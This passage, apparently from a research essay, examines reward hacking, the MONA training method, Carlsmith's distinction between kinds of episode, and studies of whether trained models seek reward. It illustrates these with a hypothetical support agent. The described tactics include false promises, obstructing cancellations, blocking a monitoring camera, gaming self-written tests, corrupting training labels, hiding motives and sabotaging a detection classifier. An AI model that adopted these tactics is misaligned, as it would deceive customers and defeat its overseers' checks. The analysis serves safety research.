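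They object to prejudgement mainly because it limits performance, since an agent can't learn a strategy that its raters underrate. They point to AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. But a proof checker returns a result almost at once and is very hard to fool, whereas a renewal takes a year and the agent can influence the record.

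Silver and Sutton sketch a reward that adapts to the user, rather than one fixed number for the agent to maximise. A neural network combines several signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, these could include heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, so people can correct a badly chosen reward by trial and error. Silver and Sutton accept that agents with long-term goals give people fewer chances to intervene, and that their scheme doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

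Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a capable agent could game every reward signal the original paper lists. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a student's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the user's feedback also counts, the agent gains by pressuring the user to give good feedback. Having a system choose among 100 such signals doesn't help if every combination is dangerous. Trial and error also stops working once an agent can foresee a correction and plan around it.

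Byrnes writes about future agents much more capable than the support agent, and argues from examples without proving that every combination of signals would fail. The support company has a more ordinary problem with the scheme. Customers who believe a false promise are satisfied in the first week, so their satisfaction would not lead to any change in the network until much later.

### Two kinds of reward hacking

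Liang and colleagues also distrust early judgement. They showed that the agent can cause raters' mistakes, whereas Silver and Sutton worry about raters who make honest mistakes. Shoppers rated a lying assistant about as highly as an honest one until they found out what they had bought.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that early judgement invites this kind of deception. They argue that judgement after the fact invites something harder to detect, and they divide reward hacking into two kinds:

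- In *single-step* reward hacking, the agent takes one undesired action and receives a high reward for it.
- In *multi-step* reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return, and at least two of its steps are needed for that return but not enough on their own.

A false promise that pleases a rater is a single-step hack. In a multi-step hack, the support agent might tidy up a customer's account in January and replace the contact address with an old one. In November it would send the renewal notice to that address, so the customer would miss the chance to cancel. Either action alone would achieve nothing, and would look like routine administration to a manager who reviewed it.

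Multi-step hacks are harder to catch partly because so many sequences of actions are possible, and partly because early steps can corrupt the evidence that people use to judge later ones. Training can also find strategies that no expert understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But if the reward is flawed, a strange plan that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and experts may be unable to tell which.

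### How MONA works

MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its whole return, including later rewards. MONA credits an action at step *i* with only

immediate reward at step *i* + approval at step *i*

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training program splits each episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs the usual update. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer understands how each step helps. For example, asking a customer for the file that failed to import doesn't solve the problem by itself, but an overseer will approve because the agent needs the file to find the fault.

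Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes an ordinary agent's control incentive over later states and rewards, because no path in the causal diagram leads through them to what MONA optimizes. The agent keeps a control incentive only over the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval. In the example of the old address, the reward for the January step depends on the overseer's judgment in January, and the missed notice in November doesn't change it.

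The theorem describes incentives, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model may have learned bad behaviour before this training began. It may also learn a multi-step reward hack if the first step happens to be rewarded by itself.

### An agent that writes its own tests

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that is now old, to solve short Python problems in two steps. Gemini first wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output. A judge model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered a range of cases. Gemini then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed.

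One of the problems was to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If all ten tests use triangles that do, every test is correct, and a program that always answers "yes" passes them all. Suppose that with varied tests the program would pass only 60%. The test-writing score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score, so the credit for writing the tests would be:

| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
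|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| All "yes" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training therefore favours the easy tests. MONA doesn't penalise them, but it gives the model no reason to prefer them.

The researchers trained ten models with each method. Ordinary training taught the models to write easy tests, and they earned higher measured reward than the MONA models. But the MONA models' programs did better on high-quality tests that the models had not written. Models under both methods had the same scores to learn from and tried easy tests during training, so the difference came from which behaviour the updates reinforced.

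The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They believe this prompt affected what the model tried. The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a language model but gives little evidence about how often such hacks would arise in normal training.

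In a second experiment, the model reviewed loan applications in two steps and could raise its reward by using a piece of information it was supposed to ignore. After ordinary training, its decisions depended on this information even though a monitor checked the first step. The model trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on it.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment allowed longer strategies. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each step that pushes a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step that doesn't. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended solution takes eight steps and the hack takes twenty, the intended solution earns 0.93 and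 the hack earns 1.82.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from a policy that solves the task as intended, then varied how many steps of reward the agent was trained to maximize. With one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When blocking the view took more boxes, the agent found the hack only at longer horizons. In another test, an agent that started out always blocking the camera unlearned the habit under MONA about as fast as a new agent learned the task, so MONA can remove the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

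Adding random errors to the approval made the agent less competent at short horizons. At each level of error that the researchers report in detail, some longer horizon still gave good performance without hacking. They could find that horizon because they could see when the agent hacked, but a developer who can't recognise the hack would have to guess which horizon to use.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the published results and then replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one made of two classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it would lead to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

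| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data that the original researchers released, so they aren't an independent replication. Only two of the three ordinary runs in the original experiment learned to hack. The third row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to hack. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. A longer run could produce a competent agent or cause the hacking to return. The learned overseer also needed examples of hacking, whereas MONA is attractive partly because nobody has to recognise the hack.

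### When approval depends on the outcome

One of MONA's negative results matters most for the support company. Farquhar and colleagues returned to the loan task and had a frozen model continue from the agent's first step and make the decision. They used that decision's score as approval for the first step, rather than judging how good the step looked. This looks safe because the frozen model never changes, so the agent can't coordinate with its future self.

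Multi-step hacking returned anyway. The agent learned to write first steps that led the frozen model to use the forbidden information. Training still scored only one step, but that score now included the outcome.

The support company's forecasts have a similar effect, with customers in place of the frozen model. Even if the company rewards each conversation separately, the agent gains by steering customers towards whatever raises the forecast. A predictor that used only the transcript would not depend on the customer's later reaction, but if the company fitted it to billing records, it would still score replies higher when they discouraged people from cancelling.

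Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. For the support company, they might look like this:

| Source of the approval | Example |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | A manager asks whether the reply would help them close the case |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | A manager judges whether the reply is a good start and leaves the rest to the agent |
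| A stronger predictor makes the judgement | Traders bet on the result of the case |
| The overseer finishes the task, and the result counts | A manager takes over the conversation |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The agent serves a simulated customer for a year |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The company waits for the renewal |

The last row is ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have come up with or carried out.

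The prediction market in the third row shows how easily approval turns into a forecast. Suppose traders earn money for correctly predicting which customers the database will record as renewals. If they notice that the agent has sent a renewal notice to a dead address, they will raise the price. The price would be accurate, and the agent would earn approval for a trick the company doesn't want. The company might never learn why the price rose, and perhaps no trader would understand the whole trick either, since each may know only one part.

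Approval is therefore safer because of the question the judge answers. A support manager can judge whether a reply helps the customer, while the market forecasts what the database will show. The company loses this protection if it tells its managers to approve whatever they think will lead to a recorded renewal.

One of MONA's theorems also implies that better foresight helps only if the overseer applies it to what people want. If the approval exactly equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect after the action, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for that reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove this to show that MONA doesn't have to reduce performance. But in the camera world, the policy that collects the most measured reward blocks the camera, so an overseer who perfectly predicted that reward would approve of blocking it. MONA stayed safe in the experiment because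 the researchers calculated approval from the intended goal.

### What early judgement misses

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could, without earlier preparation, write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers. *Scalable oversight*, a family of methods that help judges evaluate work they couldn't evaluate unaided, is meant to deal with such cases. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining it with MONA. They argue that early judgement with better oversight will be safer for very capable models than the hindsight feedback Liang and colleagues propose.

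*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* shows that horizon length matters little for hacks that fit inside one reply. It compares training on single replies with training on the average score over a whole simulated conversation. In both cases, the policy exploited some of the same weaknesses, such as the reward model's tendency to give higher scores to replies that stack several questions together.

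How well early judgement works also depends on who is judging. Liang and colleagues' raters were the shoppers, who couldn't see the product data. The support company's overseer can check the product plan to see whether an export button is due next month. So some of the evidence against foresight feedback is evidence against asking the least informed person. The overseer still can't check what depends on the future, such as whether the customer will need reports in March.

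Judging actions early also rules out strategies whose value no overseer can see. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn a move like AlphaGo's. Silver and Sutton see such discoveries as the main benefit of learning from experience, while Farquhar and colleagues see them as a source of danger. Byrnes thinks both are right, because plans that people don't understand make an agent more capable but also less safe. He considers MONA too limiting and thinks the most capable AI will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets this.

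For example, the support agent might discover that customers who invite a colleague in the first week tend to stay for years. An overseer who doesn't know this would see no reason to approve when the agent suggests inviting a colleague. The company could still learn this from an experiment and tell its overseers, who would then start to approve. This is slower than letting the agent learn directly from renewals, but people can find out why a tactic works before training reinforces it. If research showed that the invitations worked mainly by making it awkward to leave, the company could decide not to use them.

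An agent trained with MONA can also outperform the experts whose approval it learns from. Suppose the approval exactly equals the value of having an expert take over after the agent's reply. If three possible replies would lead to renewal rates of 60%, 62% and 65% once the expert took over, and the expert would normally choose the second, the agent learns to choose the third. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this condition the agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation. The proof shows only what is possible, because nobody has exact values for a result a year away.

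Approval can be inaccurate in some respects and still train a good agent. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), whether rewards for individual steps lead to the best actions for the final outcome depends only on how those rewards rank the available actions. An overseer can therefore rate every reply 20 points too high without doing harm, but consistently rating a cheerful reply one point above a more useful, candid one teaches the wrong behaviour. The paper also warns that a score based only on the latest exchange can miss earlier evidence. For example, offering a customer a larger plan may look sensible unless the overseer remembers that the customer began by saying their office was closing.

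Giving up outcome feedback therefore matters less when people already understand the work well. Experienced support staff probably know most of what makes a good reply, so the company may lose little. A laboratory looking for a new material would lose more, because it wants ideas that experts haven't had. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, which they considered weak enough for developers to catch and fix reward hacking as it appeared. They thought it could be worth using where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

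### Which mistakes come to light

Farquhar and colleagues prefer single-step hacks to multi-step ones because a person can examine one action more easily than a long strategy. This argument, which they call pragmatic, requires steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. If the company treated a whole year of service as one step, the overseer would again have to evaluate a long strategy, which MONA is meant to avoid. But someone who reviews small steps separately won't notice how the January address change connects with the November notice. MONA protects against this by giving the agent no credit for the connection, whether or not anyone notices it.

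The company should also consider whether later evidence would expose a mistake. Suppose its overseers approve of false promises in January. When customers leave in December, the company can see that the approvals were too generous. But if it rewards renewals instead and the agent learns to obstruct cancellations, the renewal rate rises, so the figures the company would normally check make the agent look successful.

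A company that trains an agent on approval can keep the observed results as a separate check, while one that trains on results needs other evidence to find out whether the agent has gamed them. With approval, the company can still find the more serious errors, although this may take a year. This is a strong reason to prefer approval when overseers are reasonably well informed. If their foresight is close to guesswork, the check will mainly confirm that the agent isn't learning much.

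### Adding late results back in

Most practical systems will want some benefit from real results. One compromise is to count outcomes for a few steps and use approval after that:

immediate rewards over the next *M* steps + approval of what follows

The support company could reward the agent if a customer's import works within the hour and leave the rest to an overseer. This suits results that arrive quickly and are hard to fake. Looking more steps ahead (a larger *M*) usually allows a more capable agent and more elaborate hacks, although Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which looking two steps ahead earns −91 and looking one step ahead earns 91.

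The company could also treat a forecast as an advance on the final reward. Let *F*₀ be the forecast before the conversation, *F* the forecast on day seven, and *Y* the result, which is 1 for a renewal and 0 otherwise. The agent receives

*F* − *F*₀ on day seven, then *Y* − *F* on day 365

The two rewards add up to *Y* − *F*₀, so the day-seven forecast cancels out. An agent that inflates it from 0.4 to 0.9 gains half a point in January and loses it in December. This is a form of *potential-based shaping*, which *Agentic In-Context Learning* describes as a way to give intermediate rewards without changing which actions are best for the outcome. It removes the incentive to inflate the forecast only if both rewards count towards the same action. The agent still has the full incentive to manipulate the renewal. It also trains for a year on early rewards that the company hasn't yet corrected.

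Giving late results a small weight limits that incentive. Suppose the reward is approval plus 0.05 × *Y*. No trick can raise the chance of renewal by more than 100 percentage points, so the agent never gains by giving up more than 0.05 of approval. Overseers can therefore deter any trick they clearly dislike by giving it low approval. But if an honest reply and a frightening one earn the same approval, and the frightening one leads to more renewals, it still earns more reward on average. Standard GRPO makes this worse because it rescales reward differences within each group, which can magnify small ones.

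The same rescaling affects rare audits with large penalties. Suppose a false promise earns 0.18 more than an honest answer, as it did after the company retrained its predictor. The company audits 5% of conversations a year later, and an audit exposes four out of five false promises, so each false promise has a 4% chance of being caught. A penalty above 4.5 would make false promises earn less than honest answers on average, since 0.04 × 4.5 = 0.18.

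Under standard GRPO, though, no penalty would be large enough. In a group with two false promises and two honest answers, there is a 92% chance that the audits catch neither false promise, and training then reinforces both. When the audits catch at least one, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards limits the effect of even an enormous penalty, so on average training still favours lying. For the penalty to work as intended, the company would have to drop that division or use a different method.

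Audits may be more useful for checking the overseers than for rewarding the agent. The company could follow 1,000 randomly chosen customers for a year, compare their results with the January approvals, and have people work out where the overseers went wrong. Those people would then change the overseers' guidance, and no conversation's reward would depend on its own result. Outcomes would still have some influence on what gets rewarded, particularly if the company kept whichever overseers produced the most renewals, but with one choice a year that influence would be weak. If one candidate overseer in 100 would approve of obstructing cancellations, and the company kept the one with the most renewals out of five, it would pick such an overseer at most about 5% of the time.

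The auditors would need better information than the billing database, which records an obstructed cancellation as a success. They could call customers who stayed to ask whether they had meant to, and read the full history of accounts whose contact details had changed. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested such a design, so we don't know how much of MONA's protection it would keep. A random audit could also miss an agent that mistreats only a few people. If 2% of customers are easy to pressure, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. The auditors would need to check those cases individually, because mistreatment of so few customers would barely change the average.

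## Do these incentives give a model goals that outlast its training episodes?

The support agent's trick with the old address takes ten months to work, so an agent that learns it might seem to have a goal that lasts the year. That goal might not end in December, when the company counts the renewal. A model that still pursued reward after that would have reason to influence next year's predictor and the next audit, although neither can affect the reward for January's conversation.

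### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode" in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might behave well in training in order to gain power later. The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit of work the developer finds natural, such as a game of chess or one chat with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the period in which an action's consequences can affect the training update for that action. Training can directly penalise a model for ignoring consequences within that period, but not for ignoring later ones.

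The support agent's intuitive episode is one conversation. Its incentivized episode depends on the reward, even if the conversation always takes ten minutes:

| Reward for a conversation in January | Incentivized episode |
|---|---|
| An overseer's immediate approval | Minutes |
| The forecast on day seven | Seven days |
| The renewal | Twelve months |
| The forecast as an advance, corrected by the renewal | Twelve months |

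The day-seven forecast is about December, but it can't depend on anything that happens after day seven. Suppose the agent schedules a message to the customer for November. If the company rewards the renewal, the customer's reaction to that message affects the training update. If it rewards the forecast, the company could delete the message on day eight without changing the reward. In that case, scheduling the message increases the reward only if the message is in the record given to the predictor and raises the forecast.

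Carlsmith counts only causal influence of this kind, though he accepts that a perfect forecaster would produce the same updates as waiting for the outcome. Another difficult case for the definition is a model that wants gold coins over all time. It might collect more coins in ten minutes than a model that wants only the coins it can get in that time, if the longer goal is simpler and leaves more capacity for finding coins. One commenter calls the concept confused and argues that it makes some things look impossible by definition when they may only be rare.

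The two kinds of episode can also differ when one conversation affects the next. Carlsmith imagines an agent that can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The support agent might face this choice if writing notes for tomorrow leaves it less time for today's customer. GRPO compares attempts that all start with the same notes from yesterday. If those notes are good, two attempts that skip writing notes earn 11 points each, and two that write them earn 10. If there are no notes from yesterday, they earn 1 and 0. Skipping has an advantage of +0.5 either way, so training discourages writing notes, even though every day's agent would earn more if they all wrote them.

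This changes when training rewards renewals and the same customer comes back. Notes that the agent writes in January help the copy that talks to the customer in July, and both conversations affect whether the customer renews in December. Training can then reward the January agent for helping its later copy, including by helping it obstruct a cancellation.

An outer loop of selection can lengthen the incentivized episode further, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' tests. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Mark Xu, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the developer keeps the agent that does best in the last game. This favours agents that sacrifice earlier games to prepare for the last, if the game allows it. Similarly, if a support company chose between versions of its agent by their results over three years, it would create some pressure for the agent to care about results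 over that period. Carlsmith expects outer loops to be much weaker than the ordinary updates in many cases, though.

### Long episodes and longer goals

A year-long incentivized episode gives the agent no direct reason to care about the year after. But a goal that extends past the episode can earn the same reward as one that doesn't. Suppose one model wants the customer to renew in December and another wants the customer to stay as long as possible. Both will fix the customer's broken import. They act differently only when the goals conflict, as when a half-price offer secures this renewal but makes the customer refuse to pay full price next year. The model with the longer-term goal may then withhold the offer and earn less reward, so training pushes against that goal, but only weakly if such conflicts are rare.

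Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes make goals of this kind at least somewhat more likely. A model trained on results a year away gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, so it may already have most of the skills and habits of attention it would need to pursue an even longer-term goal. Carlsmith also suspects that a model trained to care about a year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about five minutes, but can't justify this intuition, since "five minutes" isn't obviously a simpler goal than "a month".

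This argument is plausible but has no experimental support. Most of the agents that ran the simulated wholesaler struggled to act on delayed effects at all, so the skills the argument concerns may still be limited.

A model whose goal ends with the episode may still be unsafe. If the episode lasts a year, a model that wants reward within the episode has a reason to join any attempt to seize the reward process, provided the attempt will succeed within that year. Carlsmith therefore expects such models to resemble schemers more closely as episodes get longer.

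### Teaching long-term aims with early rewards

The company might avoid year-long episodes and still want an agent that cares about the long term. Carlsmith considers a developer who wants a model to maximise a company's profit over the next year, but doesn't have time to run many year-long trials. The developer instead rewards short-term behaviour that seems likely to lead to profit, hoping that the model will come to care about the profit itself. Rewarding the support agent based on forecasts or an overseer's approval can be a form of this approach.

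The model may learn to please the evaluator, as the shopping assistants did. But if the evaluator is good enough, a model that sincerely pursues profit may do as well or better. Carlsmith compares this model to an employee whose supervisor judges long-term value so well that the employee doesn't need to think about the supervisor.

If training succeeds, it brings a different risk, because the model then has a goal that extends past its incentivized episode. How far ahead the model looks now depends on what the evaluator rewards it for thinking about, rather than on the length of the episode. Early judgements also make it hard to distinguish between long-term goals. A plan may look likely to make the company successful in three years, but the evaluator might be unable to tell whether it will also harm other people. Someone who waited three years could see the harm. Similarly, an agent that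 wants satisfied customers and one that wants "renewed" entries in the database might behave identically in their first weeks.

This complicates the case for early approval. MONA removes the direct incentive to influence later states, but an overseer who rewards good reasoning about next year's outcomes may still train the model to have goals about those outcomes. It is an open question whether the model learns such goals or only learns to write replies that overseers like.

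### Reward within the episode or beyond it

A model might also learn to pursue reward itself. An *on-episode reward-seeker* pursues only the reward that will reinforce its current action. A *beyond-episode reward-seeker* pursues reward for a broader self, such as every copy that shares its weights.

The two kinds of model differ most clearly in whether they would give up reward now to influence later evaluators. Suppose the company asks its agent to label old conversations for training next year's predictor, and rewards accurate labels. An on-episode seeker will try to get a good mark for the labelling. A beyond-episode seeker may mislabel some false promises as helpful replies, so that next year's predictor is more lenient towards its successors. This model would be corrupting the training labels on purpose, whereas in the earlier example the corruption was a side effect of obstructing cancellations.

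A model could come to identify with its copies in other episodes before reinforcement learning begins. The text it learns from usually treats an AI system as a single entity with one name, and developers often train a consistent character into all copies. Weak evidence that a model might act on this identity comes from one that researchers had deliberately taught to hack rewards. When they asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect reward hacking, it tried to make the classifier worse, even though nobody was going to apply the classifier to that episode.

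Training can discourage goals that extend beyond an episode when episodes interact. A developer might reward a model in a separate episode for honestly confessing how it behaved in an earlier one. If a full confession would lead the developer to fix an exploit, a model with goals beyond the current episode has a reason to keep quiet, but it loses reward if it does. Agents rewarded separately for different parts of a shared codebase face a similar choice if they can help one another by giving up some of their own reward. But if every episode is isolated, a model with these goals loses little reward, and the goals may survive.

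A beyond-episode seeker could also hide its motive so that training doesn't remove it, which researchers call *goal-guarding*. Goal-guarding takes skill and a fairly stable idea of which copies count as "self". Developers may favour such models by accident, because a model that hides its motive passes more of their tests. An on-episode seeker's goal doesn't depend on whether the company deploys it, so it has less reason to hide its motive from a test that rewards honesty.

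One researcher who weighed these pressures in 2026 tentatively estimated a 55% chance that a near-future model would be an on-episode seeker, 25% that it would be a beyond-episode seeker that guards its goal, and 20% that it would be a beyond-episode seeker that doesn't. These figures assume that the model is one of the three types, so they don't estimate how likely a model is to seek reward at all. They also depend heavily on the researcher's guess that near-future models won't be good at goal-guarding.

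### Reward as a habit or a goal

Training on reward doesn't have to give a model the goal of getting reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner (2022) for the point that a model can reliably act in ways that earn high reward without any concept of reward. *Physics of RL* points out that, at the extreme, a model could memorise a good action for every training environment. The support agent's false promises could be a habit learned this way.

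*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, extends the distinction to cheating. A coding model with a narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped is reward hacking, but it may never think about rewards. A reward-seeker does think about what earns reward, and may behave well as long as good behaviour earns it.

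Training can make thinking about reward more common, though. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread under selection. In a toy policy trained with GRPO, the reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action. A trait with no effect on the reward still became more common when it tended to occur in good actions, and less common when it tended to occur in poor ones. A trait that no available action displayed couldn't spread.

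Suppose 20% of the support agent's replies come with private reasoning about how the predictor will score them. Those replies earn 0.7 on average and the others earn 0.6. If each kind of reply became more common in proportion to its reward, the first kind would make up

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 22.6%

of replies after one round. GRPO's updates have a different size, but they push in the same direction. Nobody has to reward the reasoning directly, so the objection that reward shapes habits doesn't rule out reward-seeking. A habit of asking what the grader wants, followed by acting on the answer, works much like a goal.

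### Do trained models side with the grader?

Højmark and colleagues' experiment separates the two possibilities. A model that writes code in a certain style out of habit should keep that style when its beliefs about the grader change, while a reward-seeker should switch. As described earlier, they changed those beliefs by training copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. Their simplest tests involved matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in Python code.

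They had to set the grader against someone else to get a clear answer. In an early version, the documents gave the preference of only one authority. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would support EU law, and adopted the style. In the final version, the grader prefers one style and users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law prefer the opposite. A second copy of the model gets the reverse, and the measure is:

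grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it − how often it does so when the grader prefers the opposite

Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during o3's reinforcement learning, while gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The honesty test described earlier showed the same pattern. The researchers also applied the method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

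Fixed habits alone don't easily explain these results. In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 reasoned about the conflict and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model seems to have been using that representation.

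The study covers coding tasks and versions of o3 without safety training, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. Its results don't distinguish models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other goal. Every test concerned the reward for the current task, so on-episode and beyond-episode reward seekers would behave the same way. The results are therefore evidence that training can make models seek reward, but they provide little evidence about whether models seek it after the episode ends.

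*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 in a replication attempt and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The study was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does count against the idea that this kind of training always produces reward-seekers. The amount or variety of training may explain the different results.

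### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a simple model of how variety could matter. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt at a task includes reasoning about reward. Then:

average reward = *p* × reward with such reasoning + (1 − *p*) × reward without it

A model that doesn't reason about what the grader wants relies on local skills, which work in one environment and transfer poorly to others. Suppose a developer trains a model for 10,000 updates. In a single environment, the local skill can improve with all of them. If the updates are split evenly across 100 environments, each local skill gets only 100, while the skill of working out what the grader wants could improve with all 10,000 if it transfers fully. Under these assumptions, training favors reward-seeking over local skills once the number of environments exceeds some threshold. The threshold is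 higher if reward-seeking is rarer at the start of training.

The toy model assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average, that it transfers at least as well as local skills, and that every attempt is one of two kinds. One reader of the post objected that arithmetic also transfers well but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour anything that works widely, including a sincere effort to do what the user wants. Where the grader rewards what the user wants, sincere effort and reward-seeking earn the same reward, so training can't easily favour one over the other.

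Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a formal account of which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it in experiments with language models. Its measurements are meant to give researchers a common way to test the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about why traits spread. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motives that training could favour about equally. It adds that some training methods can help well-intentioned motives compete, such as *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw is acceptable, so that doing so no longer means defying them.

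For the support company, variety in training environments matters mainly before its own training starts. Support conversations are a fairly narrow task, so under the toy model's assumptions, training on them should favour local habits. But the company probably starts with a general model that a large developer has trained in many environments, and that model may already tend to work out what the grader rewards.

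### Which manipulations need a goal

Most of the support agent's manipulations require no goal beyond the episode:

| What the agent does | The least it needs |
|---|---|
| Promises a feature that doesn't exist | A habit |
| Obstructs cancellations | A habit |
| Changes an address in January so that November's notice goes astray | A habit built up by year-long rewards, or a plan that ends in December |
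| Stops making promises on learning that a new predictor penalises them, before any training against it | On-episode reward-seeking |
| Gives up reward now to make next year's predictor more lenient | Beyond-episode reward-seeking or another long-term goal |
| Behaves well in an audit only so that the company will keep using it | Beyond-episode reward-seeking or another long-term goal |

The address trick is unlikely to begin as a habit, because the agent would have to take two separate steps by chance before any reward could reinforce them. An agent that can plan would find the trick more easily, but it would only need to plan as far ahead as the renewal.

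Selection could make the last two rows harder to tell apart. If the company repeatedly let its agents label data for the next predictor and kept the agents that scored best, a habit of generous labelling might spread without any agent intending it. With one new predictor a year, that would take many years, whereas an agent that wanted the lenient predictor could try to bring it about the first time the company asked for labels.
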